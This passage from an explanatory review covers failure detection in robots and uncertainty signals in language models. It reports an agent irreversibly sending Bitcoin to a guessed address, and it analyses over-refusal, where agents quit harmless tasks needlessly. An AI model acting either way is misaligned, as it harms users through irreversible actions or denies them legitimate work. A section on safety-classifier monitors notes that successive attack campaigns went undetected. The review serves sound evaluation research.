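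Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks and on two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The results table shows averages over the five tasks. "Alarm time" is the average point at which FIPER flagged a failed run, as a share of the longest time allowed.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
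|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores | Set separately at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Set separately at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues' main result, a balanced accuracy of 78%, comes from the third row. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the threshold in this row, because that threshold treats each moment separately, so every run has many chances to cause a false alarm. The researchers also chose the threshold type and window length for both FIPER and its competitors by comparing test results, so all these figures may be somewhat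 optimistic.

The evidence for combining the scores is weaker than the average suggests. Entropy alone had a balanced accuracy of 74%. Adding the novelty score raised balanced accuracy by at most one percentage point on the three simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from the chair task, where accuracy rose from 80% to 96%, but that test had only 20 runs.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested the two scores separately on policies trained for many tasks. When the camera changed, the novelty score flagged every failure but also 78% of successful runs. Entropy flagged 73% of failures and 26% of successes, but on average its alarms came halfway through the run, while the novelty alarms came 8% of the way through. This supports using entropy to filter out harmless novelty, though the combined alarm would lose some of the early warning.

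Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold is sometimes better than requiring both to cross. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses this rule with two other scores. One reliably detects many failures, including those with dangerous movements, and the other detects failures early. Only the combination worked well on nearly all the tasks. Römer and colleagues also recommend the either-score rule where a missed failure could injure someone, since the extra false alarms may then be justified.

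### When calibration does not transfer

FAIL-Detect, an earlier method, uses one score and a conformal band with a 5% limit. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores that need no examples of failure. The most consistent was logpZO, which is related to the density scores for single images. It learns a transformation that turns observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary random noise. A new observation that becomes an unusually large noise vector is probably unfamiliar.

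The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a nut on a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, using the score that performed best in each case. An operator would have to choose a score in advance and might get lower accuracy.

Thresholds that change over time helped FAIL-Detect raise alarms early enough to be useful. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average. Sentinel's check for erratic actions raised its alarms at step 352 on average with a constant threshold, and at step 119 on average with a time-varying conformal band.

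In simulation, a band calibrated in familiar conditions still worked after Xu and colleagues moved the camera by 10 cm during a run. On the real robots, they changed the starting conditions by crumpling the towel and placing a spatula beside it, or by using a green towel to clean the spill. With a band calibrated in familiar conditions, most scores then performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. That may be reasonable if the robot's movements matter as much as the result, but it changes what the detector is meant to detect.

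They also calibrated separate bands on successful runs from each new setting, which helped. But this requires the operator to know that the setting has changed and to let the robot work there long enough to collect successful runs.

### Learning from recorded failures

When failures are safe to record, researchers can train a detector on them. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built such a detector for a four-legged robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained two world models, which are networks that predict the next video frame. They trained one on 14 videos of successful inspections and the other on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each model has a threshold for its prediction error.

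A video that only the success model predicts well counts as a success, and one that only the failure model predicts well counts as a known failure. If both models predict a video badly, it counts as an anomaly, caused for example by glare or blur. The published rule doesn't classify videos that both models predict well.

With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the system correctly classified 91% of 45 successes, 92% of 37 known failures and 91% of 53 anomalies. At the 95th percentile, the figures fell to 76%, 89% and 77%, because the higher thresholds let more videos fit both models. Ho and colleagues compared seven scores and three percentiles on these videos, so the best combination may perform worse on new ones.

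In videos about ten seconds long, classifications came an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer's. However, the researchers measured this lead at the 95th percentile, where accuracy was lower. On the real robot, the lead disappeared because each classification took about three minutes, mainly due to running the models on a remote computer.

The classes are useful because they require different responses. The robot returns to a gauge later if it recognises a known failure, and zooms in if distance has blurred the image. It could not choose between these responses from a single unfamiliarity score.

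Other methods learn from the policy's internal features. SAFE trains a small network on these features to predict whether a run will fail. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds contrast sets that vary the images and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration, so that the predictor copes better with new conditions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts failure partly from an estimate of which kind of shift is present, so unfamiliarity is one of several pieces of evidence.

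### Warning in time to act

A correct alarm can still be too late. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of each alarm with the moment the failure began, but by then a moving robot may be unable to prevent it. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measures the last moment at which an emergency stop would still work. The robot in this study carries an ungripped object on a flat tray at maximum speed, and fails if the object falls off.

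They found the last safe moment by replaying each failed run with stops at different times. Suppose the object falls at step 80. A stop at step 40 saves it, a stop at step 60 doesn't, and a stop at step 50 does. Halving the interval repeatedly might show that the last safe moment is step 54. Timeliness is the time of the alarm divided by the time of the last safe moment, so an alarm at step 50 scores 50/54 = 0.93 and one at step 11 scores 0.20.

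PREFAIL learns from runs labelled in this way, using camera images, the robot's own movements and the motion of the object relative to the tray. The table compares three versions of PREFAIL with ten versions of FAIL-Detect. An alarm counts as correct only if the run would have failed and a stop could still have prevented the failure.

| Test | Method | Alarms that were correct | Failures caught in time | Timeliness |
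|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | FAIL-Detect | 37–39% | 100% | 0.08–0.27 |
| Simulation | PREFAIL | 97–99.5% | 99.5% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Real robot | FAIL-Detect | 48–51% | 100% | 0.20–0.30 |
| Real robot | PREFAIL | 90–94% | 98% | 0.91–0.93 |

FAIL-Detect caught every failure only because it flagged every run, usually in the first third of the time available. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that OOD methods are poor at separating failures from successes in fast movements. But a conformal threshold with a 5% limit on false alarms should not flag every successful run if the calibration runs resemble the test runs. The result suggests that they differed, and may not reflect how a properly calibrated OOD alarm would perform. PREFAIL also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures from the same task. The researchers did not test FIPER.

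A timeliness close to 1 can leave too little time to react. These runs take about 1.2 seconds, and if the last safe moment came at 0.8 seconds, PREFAIL's average alarm on the real robot would come only 0.05 to 0.07 seconds before it. Later alarms score higher because stopping early wastes production time, but a robot working beside people may need a larger margin.

The robot can also respond gradually instead of stopping. In one demonstration, Shangguan and colleagues reduced the robot's speed as the predicted risk rose. It would otherwise have dropped the object after 0.86 seconds, but it finished safely in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds longer than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

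## Language models and agents on unfamiliar requests

Users of a large language model usually can't tell which requests differ from its training text, because its developers rarely publish that text.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Determining whether a model has seen a given text is itself a research problem, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes training data as increasingly large and opaque. Researchers who need OOD text therefore work around this. For example, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds errors to a chosen share of the words. This method gives a clean test of how a model handles OOD text, but it has the limitation of using a toy model.

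*OODBench* compares its images with the training data of open models and concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models have no more than 5% overlap with its OOD images. For closed models it has to rely on indirect evidence. Other work defines unfamiliarity relative to a set of reference prompts. One task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) is to name the book a passage comes from. Passages of 10 to 64 words count as in-distribution and passages of 128 words as OOD, although the model has surely read many longer passages in training.

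*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models the distribution includes the goal, the tools and the scoring rule, as well as the text of a request. For example, if a quiz starts to deduct two points for each wrong answer, a model that always guesses will do worse than before, even though the questions are the same.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly in a different language or in highly specialised jargon, so unfamiliarity still matters. But an operator who can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar can still ask whether a particular answer or action is right.

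### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a sequence probability of 0.36. This number depends on the answer's wording and length as well as its truth. *When are likely answers right?* finds that methods that search for the most probable answer, such as beam search, often produce more probable answers but fewer correct ones.

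Stated confidence is simpler to obtain because the operator only has to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the model generates the number as text, so it may not match those probabilities.

A third signal comes from asking the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia in ten differently worded answers. If we treat each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. If six answers mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, the entropy over meanings is 0.67. If all ten mean the same city, it is 0, even if that city is Sydney, so semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

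Finally, a developer with access to the model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Training requires questions with known answers.

### Overconfident but informative probabilities

After the initial training on text, developers fine-tune a model to behave as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 post-trained models on five collections of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it answered with. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were not better calibrated.

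Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models were well calibrated before fine-tuning, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training damages calibration. This conclusion rests on comparing two studies of different models. Plaut and colleagues could not check it on the models they studied, because many of the versions without fine-tuning did not answer in the right format.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful, because they can rank right answers above wrong ones. The next table comes from an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. The last two columns give points per 100 questions, where a right answer earns one point, declining earns none and a wrong answer loses two.

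| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for right against wrong answers | Points, always answering | Points, declining when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

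More accurate models generally had more informative probabilities, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Among the exceptions, SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but declining to answer helped GPT-3.5 Turbo far more because its probabilities ranked its answers better.

With calibrated probabilities, Chow's rule would set the threshold at two thirds, since the expected score p − 2(1 − p) is positive only above that. Because the probabilities were too high, Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. Those questions came from the same collections as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold would suit a new kind of question. The difference in average AUROC between collections suggests that it might not. The average was only 0.579 on WinoGrande, a set of questions about whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to,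 compared with 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Multiple choice also makes the problem easier, because the answer is a single token. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers could not test the reasoning models of the time because OpenAI did not reveal their token probabilities.

### Whether probes transfer to new tasks

A probe is trained on questions that somebody has already marked, so it is most useful if it also works on other questions. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on the activations of two small models. For Llama 2 7B, a probe trained and tested on SWAG, a set of commonsense questions, had an AUROC of 0.776. On the same test, a probe trained on general knowledge scored 0.547 and one trained on reading comprehension scored 0.534, both little better than chance.

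Ha and Vo then gave the probes some features that have the same meaning in every task, such as the entropy of the answer probabilities. This helped in most cases but not all. The probe took 4,096 activations and only four or five of the new features as input, and sometimes gave the new features too little weight.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test, training over 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), or how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the operator discards the most doubtful ones. A score of 1 is equivalent to discarding answers in the ideal order, and 0 to discarding them at random. If random discarding gives an average quality of 0.70, the ideal order 0.90 and a probe 0.80, the probe's PRR is 0.5.

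The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as the training data differ more and more from the test data. Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same throughout.

| Score | Same dataset | Several other datasets, mixed tasks | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: simple probe on middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
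| Short answers: two-layer attention-based probe | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Short answers: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers: simple probe on middle-layer activations | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long answers: sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probes scored 0.06 higher than sequence probability on familiar questions but trailed it by much more on unfamiliar ones. Only one trained method beat sequence probability on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 in the mildest setting. An operator who doesn't know what users will ask is therefore better off using sequence probability, which needs no training. For long answers, neither signal was much use outside the probe's training dataset.

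The results depend partly on how researchers grade the answers. The table uses an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the simple probe's PRR was 0.45 to 0.48 on short answers from a different task, still below its 0.68 on familiar data.

Activations still contain information about correctness on new data, since a probe trained separately on each dataset works there, but the relationship between the activations and correctness changes. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports an extreme case, where probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. If one of these probes had an AUROC of 0.7 on those answers, the other would have an AUROC of about 0.3.

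*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that models encode a correctness signal that transfers. In its experiments, small non-linear probes trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also worked on two other question sets and beat conventional probes in five of six tests. But all three sets consist of questions and answers, so the shift is fairly mild.

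The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if we separate new questions from new tasks. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes transfer reasonably well between datasets in one domain, especially within mathematics, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where probes failed when the questions required a different type of reasoning. Stacey and colleagues found that more than half of the papers they surveyed tested only one type of shift, so a probe could easily seem more robust than it was.

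### Coarse scores through an interface

Probes require access to a model's internals, but many companies use models only through a provider's interface. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, studied nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Only two of the nine provided token probabilities, so stated confidence was often the only direct signal.

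Stated confidence ranked the cases well, especially for strong models, but the models used very few distinct confidence levels. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the median number of levels was six, and the most common level accounted for a median of 58% of cases. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence is giving "yes" a 5% probability, and Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers who miss this conversion make models look less reliable than they are.

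When a model reports only a few distinct confidence values, an operator has few useful thresholds to choose from. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 600 of 1,000 cases and 0.90 to the other 400. It gets 3% of the first group wrong and 12% of the second. If it answers every case, its error rate is 6.6%. An operator who uses a confidence threshold to keep errors below 5% has to send all 400 of the less certain cases to a person, because they all have the same score.

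Asking for three decimal places worsened the ranking in all six combinations tested, because the extra digits were noise. Combining the answers to ten related questions raised the median number of levels to 228, but took ten calls instead of one. Combining answers mostly improved the ranking for weak models and sometimes worsened it for strong ones. Where token probabilities are available, Sun and colleagues recommend using them with temperature scaling, which needs only one call.

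### Questions without an answer

Some requests, like the selfie given to the food classifier, have no right answer for a score to predict. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says that a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of a drug for a dog and asks how much to give. The user hasn't given the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it or explain what is missing.

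The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and mixes over 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential details, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

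Abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. For one of these reasoning models, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention the same or made it worse.

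The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training encourages this, because it gives no credit for recognising that a question can't be answered. If so, the models mainly fail in how they respond to unanswerable questions rather than in detecting them, and a better uncertainty score would help only if it changed the response.

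A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, so few of the extra abstentions were mistaken. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. The scoring is also imperfect, because the language model that classified each response as an abstention or not agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

### Checking a safety classifier's verdicts

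Many applications send each prompt and response through a safety classifier, often a language model itself, which passes or blocks the pair. The classifier's training determines what it blocks, which may not match the policy of the company that deploys it. It can also be less accurate on new kinds of request. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) addresses both problems by estimating whether each verdict is correct under the company's policy.

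The method uses two probes on the classifier's activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. If the relevant probe puts the probability that the verdict is correct below one half, the system reverses it.

Each verdict has its own probe because the two verdicts go wrong in different ways. A "safe" verdict is wrong if it misses a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict is wrong if it blocks something harmless. Suppose the verdicts shared a probe, and that at a given score 80% of them were "safe". If 95% of the "safe" verdicts and 60% of the "unsafe" ones were correct, the best single estimate of accuracy would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. That is 7 points too low for "safe" verdicts and 28 points too high for "unsafe" ones.

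Calibrating a shared probe separately for each verdict would correct those averages, but it would still have to use the same combination of features for both kinds of mistake. In the experiments, most of the benefit came from training separate probes, which improved agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons. The table shows the results on one of two datasets. A language model produced the reference labels by applying the written policy.

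| Classifier | Agreement with policy, before | After | Missed violations caught | Harmless pairs blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% | 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | 90.6% | 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver | 78.7% | 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

The corrections follow the language model's labels, including the mistaken ones. On the other dataset, WildGuard matched human annotators on 98.7% of pairs before correction and 95.7% afterwards.

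The same probes can monitor the classifier without labels. Averaging their estimates over recent traffic estimates the error rate, just as average confidence estimates accuracy. But the result is reliable only if the probes are calibrated on current traffic, and drift can destroy that calibration. Suppose the classifier passes 1,000 pairs and the probe gives each a 4% chance of being a missed violation, which implies 40 violations. If 100 of the pairs are a new kind of attack, the probe may still give them 4% when half are violations. The true total is then 36 + 50 = 86, but the estimate is still 40.

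Sandoval and Topcu therefore treat the estimates as a warning, and collect new labels when the share of doubtful verdicts rises. They tested this by gradually adding one of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, but also in 14 of 90 runs without drift. An ordinary statistical test on the classifier's own scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later (at 13.4%) but with no false alarms. The probes' advantage therefore lies more in what they can repair than in detection.

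After an alarm, retraining the probes restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, using at most 1,500 labels each. When the researchers introduced several categories in succession, two campaigns raised no alarm. By then, the traffic that the monitor treated as normal included earlier attacks. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so nobody could tell whether these two campaigns had done harm.

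### Letting an agent quit

An agent that uses tools can do damage that a wrong answer alone can't. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to send all of their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note. The note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions assumed the first was right and sent the Bitcoin, which can't be recovered if the guess was wrong.

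The researchers tested 12 models on 144 tasks of this kind, in which the user means no harm but leaves out something important. A language model simulated the tools and chose circumstances likely to cause mistakes. It also scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each agent worked with three prompts:

- The ordinary prompt did not mention quitting.
- The permissive prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time.
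- The strict prompt told the agent that it must quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if a clearly safe action was available or it could safely find out more.

Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with this prompt noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The strict prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but these averages include open models whose behaviour it hardly changed. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10.

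The next table gives results for the strict prompt. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the expected safety score if an agent with the ordinary prompt refused tasks at random at the same rate, assuming that each refusal would score 3 because an agent that takes no action takes no risk.

| Model | Safety, ordinary → strict | Helpfulness, ordinary → strict | Tasks quit | Safety with random refusals |
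|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% | 2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% | 0.45 |

Only GPT-5 clearly did better than random refusals, so the safety gains of the other models don't show that they recognised which tasks were dangerous. Some may have quit too late, after doing something risky. Their helpfulness scores are better evidence of judgement, since random refusals without explanation would probably have been less useful than stopping to say what was unclear.

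The study can't show how often the strict prompt would make an agent quit unnecessarily, because it included no ordinary, low-risk tasks. Most everyday requests are probably harmless, so needless quits could easily outnumber justified ones, just as false alarms outnumber correct ones when OOD images are rare. If 1% of requests are dangerous and the agent quits 72% of those and 2% of the rest, 73% of its quits are unnecessary. With the strict prompt, the agent could well quit more than 2% of harmless tasks, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence of sending an email or deleting a file. Users who run into needless refusals may remove the instruction and lose its protection.

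How much harm a needless stop does also depends on whether the agent quits or asks a question. Quitting ends the task, but the user can answer a question such as "Which of these two addresses should I use?" in a few seconds. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission for a risky step and stopping altogether.
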